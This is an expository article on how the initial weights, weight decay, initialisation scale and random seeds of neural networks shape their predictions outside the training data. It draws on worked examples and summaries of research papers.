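f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, w₁x₁ + v₁x₂) + max(0, w₂x₁ + v₂x₂).

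In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1, x₂ is always 0, and the correct answer is 2x₁. As in the linear model, the gradients for v₁ and v₂ contain the factor x₂, so they are always zero. The gradients for w₁ and w₂ contain x₁ instead, so training changes these weights. Suppose they end at 1.5 and 0.5, which fits the data perfectly. The table shows what happens when x₂ becomes 5.

| Starting values of v₁ and v₂ | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (1, 5) | Output at (1, 5) with weight decay |
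|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and −0.8 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.99 |
| −0.2 and −0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the second unit's total is 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, so that unit switches off. The output then rises with x₁ at a slope of 1.5 instead of 2. The untrained weights have changed the network's response to an input it had learned correctly, which cannot happen in a linear model.

The last column adds *weight decay*, also called L2 regularisation. It adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so every gradient step with learning rate η also multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ. Fitting the data counteracts this shrinkage for w₁ and w₂, but nothing counteracts it for v₁ and v₂. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the factor is 0.9999 per step, so v₁ and v₂ keep about 0.7% of their starting values after 50,000 steps. The table ignores the slight shrinkage of w₁ and w₂. After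 only 5,000 steps, v₁ and v₂ would keep 61% of their starting values, and the output in the first row would still be about 3.3.

Weight decay makes the output at (1, 5) predictable, but that output is correct only if the target doesn't depend on x₂. If x₂ is the haulage firm's column for metres climbed, weight decay produces a model that predicts no extra fuel use for climbing.

Antisymmetric initialisation only partly solves this problem. Both copies start with the same v₁ and v₂, but their other weights differ after training, so the effects of x₂ no longer cancel exactly. The remaining effect is the same for every random draw in an infinitely wide network, because the kernel is fixed, but it varies between draws at practical widths.

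An untrained direction can be a combination of weights rather than the weight of a single input. Suppose two sensors gave identical readings throughout training. Their weights in each first-layer unit then receive equal gradients, so the difference between the weights keeps its random starting value and affects the output when the sensors disagree. If an input is always 0.1, its weight v receives a tenth of the gradient of the bias b, so v − 0.1b never changes. These rules hold for ordinary gradient descent. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it preserves the weights of inputs that are always zero but not every such combination.

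### How strongly do these weights act?

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, derive bounds for a classifier with d inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The training data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused. Training changes only the first-layer weights, which start with variance 1/d, a standard choice. If k units are on at an input in the subspace, then with high probability the slope of the output in the steepest unused direction lies between

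√(kℓ / 2md) and √(2kℓ / md).

With half the units on and half the directions unused, this is between 0.35 and 0.71, however large d is. An input whose coordinates have size 1 has length √d, which is 28 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. Training also does little to push the output far from zero once an example is clearly on the right side. A displacement much shorter than the input may therefore be enough to flip the classification.

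A steep slope at one point doesn't prove this, because units can switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that such displacements exist, and that they can point in the same direction for all inputs of a given class. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which means more than 60,000 unused directions for only 100 hidden units. They describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

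The slope is proportional to the standard deviation of the starting weights. If that standard deviation is 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the slope is at most 1/√d, and flipping the classification takes a displacement roughly as long as the input. L2 regularisation multiplies the upper bound on the slope by (1 − ηλ) at every step, as in the worked example. Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST images projected onto the subspace spanned by 32 directions, so that the remaining directions were exactly unused. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by larger factors made the network harder to fool with displacements off the subspace, but barely changed how easily displacements within it fooled the network.

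Training can also amplify the effect of a weight that it never changes. Take a linear network with one hidden unit, a(wx₁ + vx₂), trained to output 2x₁ while x₂ is always 0. If a and w both start at 0.5, gradient descent with small steps raises both to about 1.41. If v starts at 0.3, it stays there, but the effect of x₂ on the output grows from 0.15 to 0.42 per unit. He and colleagues prove that deep linear networks behave this way when the starting weights are smaller than the data require, and that training shrinks the untrained weights' effect when the starting weights are too large.

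He and colleagues bound how much a deep ReLU network's output changes off the subspace in terms of the untrained weights and the sizes of all the later layers. The later layers cannot learn to filter out a disturbance that never occurs in training. In experiments with three used inputs, two unused ones and 100 units per hidden layer, the mean squared change in output grew with the square of the untrained weights' initial size and with the square of the displacement. Weight decay reduced this change, but stronger decay also worsened the fit to the training data.

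### Does noise in the unused inputs help?

He and colleagues also consider adding random noise of size σ to the unused inputs during training while keeping the correct answers unchanged. A nonzero weight on such an input then causes errors, so training can correct it. In linear regression with N examples, the weight ends up of order 1/(σ√N), unless the target is exactly linear in the other inputs. For σ = 0.1 and 40,000 examples this is about 0.05. For σ = 0.01 and 1,000 examples it is about 3, which is larger than a typical starting weight. A little accidental noise, such as sensor noise, can therefore do more harm than none, because the model fits chance correlations between the noise and the answers. The weight takes a number of steps proportional to 1/σ² to reach this size, so stopping early limits the harm.

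Additional data helped less in ReLU networks. Across various depths and numbers of unused inputs, the squared change in output was inversely proportional to the number of training examples raised to a power between 0.33 and 0.46. Ten times as many examples therefore reduced it by a factor of two to three, compared with ten for linear networks. Someone who doesn't know which directions are unused also has to add noise to all the inputs, which blurs the relationship the network is supposed to learn.

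### Bayesian networks and constant pixels

The corner pixels of MNIST images are black in every training example, so they are a real case of inputs that are always zero. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied their effect on Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many settings of the weights. The probability of each setting depends on how well it fits the data and on a prior, a distribution over weights chosen in advance. The weight on a pixel that is always black doesn't affect the fit, so its distribution after training is the same as the prior, and each setting in the average has a fresh random value for it.

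These random values cancel on average in a linear model, but not in a network with ReLU units, which output zero when their total is negative. Suppose a unit's total is 1 and a corrupted pixel adds 3 or −3 with equal probability. The unit outputs 4 or 0, so its average output is 2 instead of 1.

The resulting loss of accuracy can be large. In one comparison, a Bayesian version of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image-recognition network, beat a conventionally trained one by more than five percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. On heavily pixelated images, it scored 44% and the conventional network 69%. On MNIST with added Gaussian noise, a fully connected Bayesian network scored 43.2% and a conventional one 70.6%, although both exceeded 98% on clean images.

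Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST images along selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the Bayesian network's performance but hardly affected the conventional network's. The two networks were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. The researchers then designed a prior that keeps first-layer weights small in directions where the data barely vary. This prior raised the accuracy of a Bayesian convolutional network on noisy MNIST images from 32.7% to 58.3%, but Bayesian networks remained worse than conventional ones on some other corruptions.

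The conventional networks had the benefit of weight decay, but on corrupted MNIST they did about as well without it, apart from some corruptions such as Gaussian noise. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to small default starting weights. When they drew the starting weights from ranges between ±0.001 and ±1, smaller weights gave better accuracy under most corruptions. (The starting scale also affects which features a network learns.)

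This robustness does not contradict the fragility that Melamed and colleagues prove, because they consider the worst possible displacement. A random displacement across ℓ unused directions typically has about 1/√ℓ of its length along the direction in which the output changes fastest. With 400 unused directions, random noise therefore changes the output about 20 times less than a worst-case displacement of the same length, as long as few units switch on or off.

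### Disagreement as a warning

The leftover randomness can also be useful. A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts. Their outputs agree at the training points, where r is zero, and can differ widely elsewhere, so a large spread can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) interpret the wide-network formula as a function that all members share plus a random r for each member. They note that the spread is not that of a Bayesian posterior, because the initial functions vary according to a different kernel from the one that governs training. Adding a suitable random function to each member makes the spread match the posterior's in the limit of infinite width and makes the predictions more cautious.

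Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a related method. Member j of the ensemble outputs gⱼ(x) + pⱼ(x), where pⱼ is a random network that stays fixed and gⱼ is trained until the sum fits the data. The trainable part thus has to learn y − pⱼ(X). If gⱼ is very wide and starts from zero, the formula gives

k(x, X) K⁻¹ y + pⱼ(x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ pⱼ(X),

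which is the decomposition of Zhang and colleagues with pⱼ in place of f₀. Antisymmetric initialisation removes a random function that is there by accident, whereas a randomised prior function adds one on purpose. Its size and shape no longer depend on which starting weights are convenient for training. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a regularised version of the method, trained on randomly perturbed answers, produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

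Randomised prior functions were developed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If the program has received no reward so far, every member of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in situations the program has never encountered. The members then agree, so nothing directs the program towards unexplored situations. If the members have different prior functions, some are likely to predict a reward in those situations, which can lead the program to explore them.

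Disagreement is nevertheless an unreliable measure of error. In the wide-network formula, the spread comes entirely from r, which doesn't depend on the correct answers. An ensemble trained on a straight line and one trained on a parabola at the same inputs would have the same spread at x = 5, even if the first were right on average and the second far off. Multiplying all the initial functions by ten would also make the spread ten times larger with the same data.

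Weight decay can remove the disagreement between networks that warns of an unfamiliar input. In the worked example, the networks in the first two rows of the table differ by 4 at the input (1, 5), which no training example resembles. After 50,000 steps of weight decay they differ by 0.01. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the good accuracy of deep ensembles on corrupted images to this effect, because the outputs of regularised networks do not depend on directions absent from the training data. This is desirable when corruption changes a pixel that was always black in training, but in the haulage example every network in the ensemble would wrongly predict that hills do not affect fuel use.

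Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, examined the sources of the spread in predictions at finite width, where both the initial function and the kernel vary between random starts. The variance due to the kernel shrinks in proportion to 1/width but was still noticeable in fairly wide networks. In a toy problem with two inputs, the variance due to the initial functions depended on the distance from the data, while that due to the kernels depended on the angle.

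They then tested whether the spread could pick out images from unfamiliar datasets. Their score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image produces a larger spread than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Ensembles trained on MNIST scored 0.974 on pictures of clothing. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, scored 0.884 on LSUN scene photographs but only 0.557 on photographs of house numbers. In the kernel picture, the spread is small wherever the network can reconstruct its own initial function from the training inputs, which can happen even for images whose content is completely different from the training data.

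Kobayashi and colleagues also built ensembles whose members shared the same starting weights and differed only in an added random function, much like randomised priors. This raised the MNIST score to 0.988 but lowered the score on house numbers to 0.455, which is worse than chance. With a larger network, WideResNet 28-10, subtracting each member's initial function improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets, although the threshold for highlighting an improvement was lenient (p < 0.2). The disagreement that initial functions add between members thus helped detection in one setting and hurt it in another, and the theory does not predict which will happen for a given network and dataset.

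## Do the starting weights still matter when a network learns its own features?

The formula for very wide networks assumes that training barely moves the weights. In most practical networks the weights move much further, and the hidden units come to respond to features of the data instead of random combinations of the inputs. How far the weights move depends partly on their starting size.

### How the scale of the weights sets the regime

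A linear network with two hidden units is enough to see the difference:

f(x) = u₁u₂x − v₁v₂x.

Suppose the correct answer is 2x and all four weights start at the same value s, so the initial output is zero. Gradient descent with small steps keeps the two u weights equal, and likewise the two v weights. It raises u and lowers v, keeping their product at s², and stops when u² − v² = 2.

If s = 10, u ends at 10.05 and v at 9.95, so each weight has changed by about 0.5%. If s = 0.1, u ends at 1.41 and v at 0.007, so one has grown fourteenfold and the other has shrunk almost to zero. The NTK, which here is 2(u² + v²) times the product of the two inputs, stays nearly constant in the first case and grows a hundredfold in the second. Large starting weights lead to the kernel regime because they can fit the data with a tiny relative change. Small weights have to grow before they can fit it, and the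 ones that help with the task grow fastest.

Width has a similar effect to large starting weights, because the change needed to fit the data is spread over many units. With 10,000 such pairs of units, weights that start at 0.1 also change by only 0.5%. Whether a starting weight counts as small therefore depends on the network's width.

Small weights also shrink the initial function f₀. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, dividing all the weights by ten divides the output by a hundred. But feature learning doesn't remove f₀ by itself. f₀(x) remains an added term in Domingos's theorem, which *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends to training with random batches, momentum and Adam. The extended version describes the expected output of smooth networks, up to an error proportional to the learning rate.

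### Two curves through the same points

Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, show how the regime changes the fitted function when there is only one input. Apart from a scaling factor, their network is

f(x) = Σ cⱼ max(0, aⱼx − bⱼ),

so unit j has a kink at bⱼ/aⱼ. For each unit, the quantity c² − a² − b² stays constant during training with very small steps. The reason is that the gradient for a and b contains the factor c, while the gradient for c contains ax − b. If a and b start much larger than c, training mostly changes c and the kinks stay where they are. If c starts much larger, the kinks move. The balance between the layers thus matters as well as the overall scale.

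When the kinks stay fixed and the output weights start near zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights. This favours spreading a bend over many units. A slope change of 1 at a single kink adds 1² = 1 to the sum, but the same change spread over 100 kinks adds only 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. With infinitely many units and evenly spread kinks, the fit becomes a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that minimises the total squared curvature, ∫f″(x)² dx.

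Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, prove a similar result when all layers train. After subtracting a suitable straight line from the data, the trained network comes within an error of order 1/√n of the predicted curve, where n is the number of hidden units. Training minimises the curvature of the change from the initial function, and the distribution of the starting weights determines how heavily curvature is penalised at each point. Uniform draws with a wide enough range of biases give a constant penalty and hence the cubic spline. If weights and biases have a normal distribution with variance 1, the penalty is proportional to (1 + x²)². It is then 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0, so the curve bends more near zero.

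In the adaptive regime, the kinks gather at data points and the fit approaches a linear spline, which joins the points with straight lines, though the evidence for this is weaker. Williams and colleagues show that kinks move towards a data point if its error is large and opposite in sign to a weighted average of the neighbouring errors, and they illustrate the clustering on a sine wave. They don't prove that the final function is a linear spline. According to the public NeurIPS 2019 assessment of the paper, reviewers found this part less clear and rigorous than the kernel part. But *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) also reports kinks concentrating near data points at intermediate starting scales, with a final fit close to a linear spline.

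The table compares the two splines on the five points of x² from the earlier worked example, at x = −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1. The third row is calculated for an infinitely wide network that trains only its output weights, starting from zero. Its input weights are 1 or −1, it has no output bias, and its kinks are spread evenly between −2 and 2.

| Curve | Slope at x = 1 | Output at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
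| Linear spline, continued straight | 1.50 | 7.0 |
| Natural cubic spline, continued straight | 1.71 | 7.9 |
| Wide network, output weights trained | 1.69 | 7.1 |
| x² | 2.00 | 25.0 |

The cubic spline is steeper at the edge of the data because its slope is still rising on the last segment. The wide network has almost the same slope there, but it keeps bending beyond the data, and its slope falls to 1.49 by x = 2. It bends because some of its units are on at every training point and switch off only further out, for example at x = 1.5. Training uses these units to fit the data, but there are no data to correct the bends where they switch off. Jin and Montúfar's theorem for a single input therefore covers only the interval between the outermost training points.

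On other data, the output beyond the last point can be constant in one regime and keep changing in the other. For the values 1, 0 and 0 at x = −1, 0 and 1, the linear spline stays at 0 beyond x = 1, while the natural cubic spline rises with a slope of 0.25 and reaches 1 at x = 5.

The slope of 1.5 in the first row doesn't require an exact linear spline. Williams and colleagues cite a result that, in infinitely wide networks, training with a penalty on the size of the weights favours a small total amount of bending, ∫|f″(x)| dx. On the five points, the average slope rises from −1.5 on the first segment to 1.5 on the last, so the total bending is at least 3. A curve that achieves 3 can be rounded in the middle but must be straight on the two outer segments, so its slope is 1.5 as it passes the last point.

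### Composing rules or memorising answers

In transformers, the scale of the starting weights can change which rule a network applies to a new combination of familiar parts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on sequences that contain a number followed by two operation symbols. Each symbol stands for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 or subtracting 8. A sequence containing 23, "add 5", "add 1" has the answer 29, whatever its other items are.

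Of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols, 14 had correct answers in training. The pair "subtract 2, subtract 8" had a deliberately wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10, and the reverse pair never appeared. For the reverse pair, a network that has learned the individual operations should output x − 10, and one that ignores their order should output x − 6.

The researchers drew the starting weights of a layer with d inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ), so a larger γ means smaller weights. The usual choice is γ = 0.5. With 400 inputs, the width of their main model, this gives a standard deviation of 0.05, while γ = 0.3 gives 0.17 and γ = 0.8 gives 0.008. Models with large starting weights tended to give the mirrored answer, x − 6, with nearly 100% agreement in part of the range, while those with small weights tended to give x − 10. Deep models with very large starting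 weights failed even on pairs from the training data. GPT-2, OpenAI's early language model design, showed the same trend.

These accuracies are best cases because, for each of three random seeds, the researchers trained with nine learning rates and kept the highest agreement with each of the two answers, then averaged over the seeds. The task also has no single correct answer, since the training data contain an exception that a reasonable learner could extend to the reverse pair.

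Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, removed this ambiguity by leaving out both orders of the pair. With weight decay fixed at 0.01, GPT-2 models fell into three groups as the weights became smaller. The groups' representative settings were as follows:

| Starting scale | New sequences with familiar pairs | Unseen pairs |
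|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.2 (large weights) | poor | poor |
| γ = 0.5 | good | poor |
| γ = 0.8 (small weights) | good | good |

In the heatmap, "poor" on familiar pairs means accuracy below 90%. In one of the analyses, the cutoff between the last two groups is 50% accuracy on unseen pairs. The network at γ = 0.5 would have passed an ordinary test on held-out examples.

The internal differences fit this picture. In the networks with small starting weights, many units of the first attention layer ended up with nearly parallel input weights, which makes the layer behave like a much smaller one. Their embeddings, the vectors that represent each symbol, arranged the numbers in regular order. Networks with large starting weights showed neither pattern. In the two-layer models, masking parts of the computation indicated that networks with small starting weights applied the operations one after the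 other, while those with large starting weights combined the two symbols into a single code for the pair.

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, suggest how the scale produces this effect. They mixed sequences that followed an addition rule with sequences whose answers were random and had to be memorised. At γ = 0.3, a two-layer transformer learned both kinds at nearly the same speed, and its loss on held-out rule combinations hardly changed. At γ = 0.8, it learned the rule much faster than the random answers, and its held-out loss fell.

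When all the weights are tiny, the first updates to a symbol's embedding depend only on which answers occur in sequences that contain the symbol. Sequences with the symbol for "add 20" have answers 9 higher on average than those with "add 11", so the two embeddings quickly move apart. Symbols with random answers all have similar answer distributions, so their embeddings stay close together at first and the network can't yet memorise separate answers for them.

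The effect also appeared on more realistic tasks, though several comparisons changed two things at once:

- On SCAN and COGS, two language tasks that test new combinations of words, small weights with strong weight decay beat large weights with weak decay. With 20,000 training examples on COGS, both settings exceeded 99% on ordinary test data but still differed clearly on new combinations. The design can't assign this difference to the starting scale alone.
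- On additions of two numbers from 0 to 999, the test set contained all sums in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600. Small weights generally led to good results on this block, and large weights did not generalise perfectly. The block is a hole in the middle of the training data, so this experiment doesn't test larger numbers.
- An image generator saw only four of the eight combinations of colour, shape and size. At the default scale it drew triangles where the label asked for circles, and with smaller starting weights it drew circles.
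- GPT-2 Medium models trained on 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) predicted text better when they started from smaller weights.

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller starting weights consistently improve language-model pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, with the largest gains on tasks that demand reasoning. It also finds a critical scale that balances reasoning against ease of training, so the weights can be too small. All four papers share a corresponding author, Zhi-Qin John Xu, so the evidence comes from overlapping teams.

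*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) reached a different conclusion about how small the starting weights should be. Ali trained two-layer transformers of width 64 on a variant of the task in which each of eight symbols stands for a random rearrangement of 16 items. The networks were trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols and tested on the other 19. Ali multiplied the usual standard deviation of the starting weights, 1/√d, by different factors and trained 12 networks for each setting, applying weight decay during a well-chosen quarter of training.

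| Starting scale relative to 1/√d | Networks above 50% on unseen pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 12 | 64.2% |
| 0.7 | 12 of 12 | 85.4% |
| 1.1 | 12 of 12 | 96.6% |

The four failures at the smallest scale scored 18% to 27%. The small weights in the 2024 experiments were further from the usual scale than any that Ali tried, since raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 at width 400 reduces the standard deviation only sixfold.

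Ali's theory predicts that the composing part of a network grows in proportion to the square of the starting scale, while memorisation has a fixed speed. But the underlying model gives every pair of symbols its own lookup table, which learns at full speed from any start, whereas in Yao and colleagues' analysis, memorised items have to pass through the same small embeddings as the rules. Ali attributes the four failures to unlucky starting draws rather than mainly to a lack of time, since the theory predicts that the composing part grows in about 640 steps and training lasted 20,000.

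The tasks may account for part of the disagreement. A network learning additions can place the numbers in order and treat each operation as a shift, but random rearrangements have no such order. Weight decay also mattered more than the starting scale in Ali's experiments. Without it, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed between 13% and 17% at every scale. Applying it only in the first quarter of training gave 15%, but applying it only in the second quarter gave 93%, slightly more than the 91% for decay throughout. In four-layer networks, constant decay gave 15% and decay in the middle of training gave about 50%. A starting scale that works in one training set-up may therefore fail in another.

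### Changing only the random seed

Even at a fixed scale, each run draws different starting weights. A computer generates these draws from a number called the random seed, which usually also determines the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much the seed matters for BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They fine-tuned it 100 times, each time starting from the same pretrained weights and training it further to judge whether one sentence implies another.

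On ordinary test data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. In these pairs, a model has to recognise that "the judge thanked the actor" doesn't imply "the actor thanked the judge". The models differed in both the starting weights of the newly added last layer and the order of the examples, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

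D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. The seed determines which of these models training returns. The functions x and x + c·max(0, x − 1) are a simple example of the same problem, because they agree on all the data below 1 but differ above it.

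Later studies changed the starting weights and the data order separately. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 paper, trained five language models with 300 million parameters for each kind of variation and measured the spread of the final loss:

| What varies | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

If the two sources acted independently, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. The lower value suggests that either source alone is enough to send training along a different path, and that the other then adds little. Five runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a third, so the table can't show which source is stronger.

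Models trained from different seeds can reach similar losses but differ more widely in what they can do. *Physics of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Their accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Results were relatively stable on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and on predicting Wikipedia text. On the other benchmarks, a difference between two architectures trained once each may mostly reflect the seeds.

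Larger models may be less sensitive to the random seed, at least in their average predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differed between models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in smaller ones. Frequent words and function words such as "the" converged more reliably than rare words and content words. Seeds thus leave the largest differences where a model has had the fewest examples, but the study used ordinary text and doesn't show whether models agree on unfamiliar kinds of input.

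*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, a November 2026 paper, is the most direct attempt to separate the effects of starting weights and data order in this setting. It combined ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders to pretrain 100 models, then measured how well each generalised after fine-tuning. Starting weights from a successful run did not tend to do well with other data orders (correlation −0.12), nor did the data order from a successful run tend to do well with other starting weights (0.02).

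On this evidence, success depends on the particular combination of weights and order, so good weights or a good order can't be chosen separately. But a correlation across ten seeds is imprecise, and values this close to zero are compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.5.

The same paper compared the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, using seven pretrained models and 14 fine-tuning runs for each. Models from the upper tiers never fell below 0.31 on the paper's generalisation score, and models from the lowest tier never exceeded 0.10. The difference was therefore already in the pretrained weights. When the researchers fine-tuned 266 models from checkpoints with nearly identical pretraining losses, the results still varied, so the difference wasn't visible in the loss.

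### Pretrained weights as a starting point

Pretraining also produces an initialisation, but its weights already contain structure. *Procedural Pretraining*, a January 2026 paper, tested whether the scale of these weights alone explains the benefit of pretraining. The researchers pretrained language models on abstract data produced by simple procedures such as sorting, then shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling preserves the size and distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement. Most of the benefit disappeared, although models pretrained on sorting kept part of it. Adding more random noise to the weights also steadily reduced the benefit.

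Fine-tuning can damage this useful structure for inputs that the new data don't cover. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain how in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. In a linear network with one hidden layer, fine-tuning changes a hidden unit's response to the new training inputs but not to inputs at right angles to all of them, just as training never changes a weight whose input is always zero. The last layer adapts to the changed responses, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones.

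The one-unit network from the previous section illustrates this, except that the untrained weight is now useful. Let the network be

f(x₁, x₂) = a(wx₁ + vx₂),

with pretrained weights w = v = 1 and a new last-layer weight a that starts at 0. The correct answer is 2(x₁ + x₂), but x₂ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data. The pretrained feature x₁ + x₂ is exactly right, and the network only needs to set a to 2.

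| Method | a | w | v | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all weights | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Train the last layer first | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Full fine-tuning raises a and w together until their product is 2. The weight v stays at 1, so the network underestimates the effect of x₂ by more than a third, even though it fits the new data perfectly. If the last layer is trained first, with the pretrained weights frozen, a reaches 2. The error is then zero, so fine-tuning the whole network afterwards changes nothing.

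Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this two-step method on ten image datasets with a shift between training and test data. They compared it with full fine-tuning and with *linear probing*, which trains only the last layer. Full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing on familiar data but 7 points less accurate on shifted data. The two-step method beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data.

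The advantage depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. If v had been 0.2 in the example, training the last layer first would have preserved a bad feature, and the output at (0, 1) would have been 0.4 instead of the correct 2. The method keeps the pretrained model's behaviour in directions that the new data don't cover, whether or not that behaviour suits the new task.

The choice of optimiser also matters for larger vision models. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) found that vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, did substantially better on shifted data when fine-tuned with AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, than with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gap was large in models whose first layer, which turns image patches into lists of numbers, received much larger gradients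 than the other layers. Freezing that layer, which holds less than 1% of the parameters, let SGD match or slightly beat AdamW.

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) found a second reason why the two-step method preserves features in language models. With cross-entropy loss, the last layer's weights grow considerably during the first step, and larger last-layer weights mean that the features need to change less during the second. This growth can also make the model's predicted probabilities less reliable, which Tomihari and Sato corrected by rescaling its outputs after training.

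## What do depth and width do, and where does the preference for simple functions come from?

Before any training, extra layers can make a network's function almost flat or make it jump between neighbouring inputs, depending on the size of the starting weights.

### How layers change the similarity of two inputs

Send two inputs through the same random network and compare the totals that the units of a layer receive for each. Let c measure how well the two lists of totals match, with 1 for lists that are proportional and 0 for lists that are unrelated. In a very wide ReLU network without biases, each layer turns c into

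c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

Two inputs at right angles to each other start at c = 0. One layer raises this to 0.32, and the next two to 0.49 and 0.60. After five layers c is 0.74, and after 50 it is about 0.99, so random ReLU layers make any two inputs look more and more alike. Doubling all the weights doesn't change this, because both lists grow by the same factor.

For tanh the size of the weights matters a great deal. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, sets out the standard theory, which is exact for infinitely wide networks. In a layer with N inputs, let each weight have variance σ_w²/N and each bias variance σ_b². After some layers the mean square of the totals settles at a steady value q*. From then on, every layer multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs by

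χ₁ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and E is the average over a standard normal variable z. The weights stretch the difference between the inputs, and the activation function then shrinks it wherever its slope is below 1.

| χ₁ | Name | Small squared distance after 50 layers | Very deep random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ordered phase | 0.5% of its original size | gives nearly the same output for every input |
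| 1 | edge of chaos | unchanged | loses differences slowly |
| 1.1 | chaotic phase | 117 times as large, if it is still small by then | gives unrelated outputs for neighbouring inputs |

In the limit of infinite depth, the output is constant in the ordered phase and discontinuous everywhere in the chaotic phase, according to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019). *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains the two phases by whether biases or weights dominate the sum each neuron computes. Large biases make the sums for two different inputs more alike, because both inputs receive the same biases. Large weights amplify the differences between the inputs.

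Even on the boundary, larger differences fade. Caesar shows that for smooth activation functions, a pair whose dissimilarity 1 − c starts at ε₀ has a dissimilarity of approximately ε₀/(1 + κε₀ℓ) after ℓ layers, where κ grows with the curvature of the activation function. With κ = 0.02, pairs that start at 0.4 and 0.2 reach 0.080 and 0.067 after 500 layers, so the first pair goes from twice as dissimilar as the second to only about 20% more dissimilar.

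These phases matter far from the data because they shape both the initial function f₀ and the kernel k. Deep in the ordered phase, all inputs are about equally similar, so correcting an error at one training input moves the output everywhere. Deep in the chaotic phase, a correction barely affects neighbouring inputs, and the output there stays close to f₀. In a deep tanh network, the mean square of the totals also gradually approaches q* whatever its starting value, so the later layers carry little information about an input's length. An input at ten times the training scale is then hard to tell apart from a training input by its length.

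### What width changes

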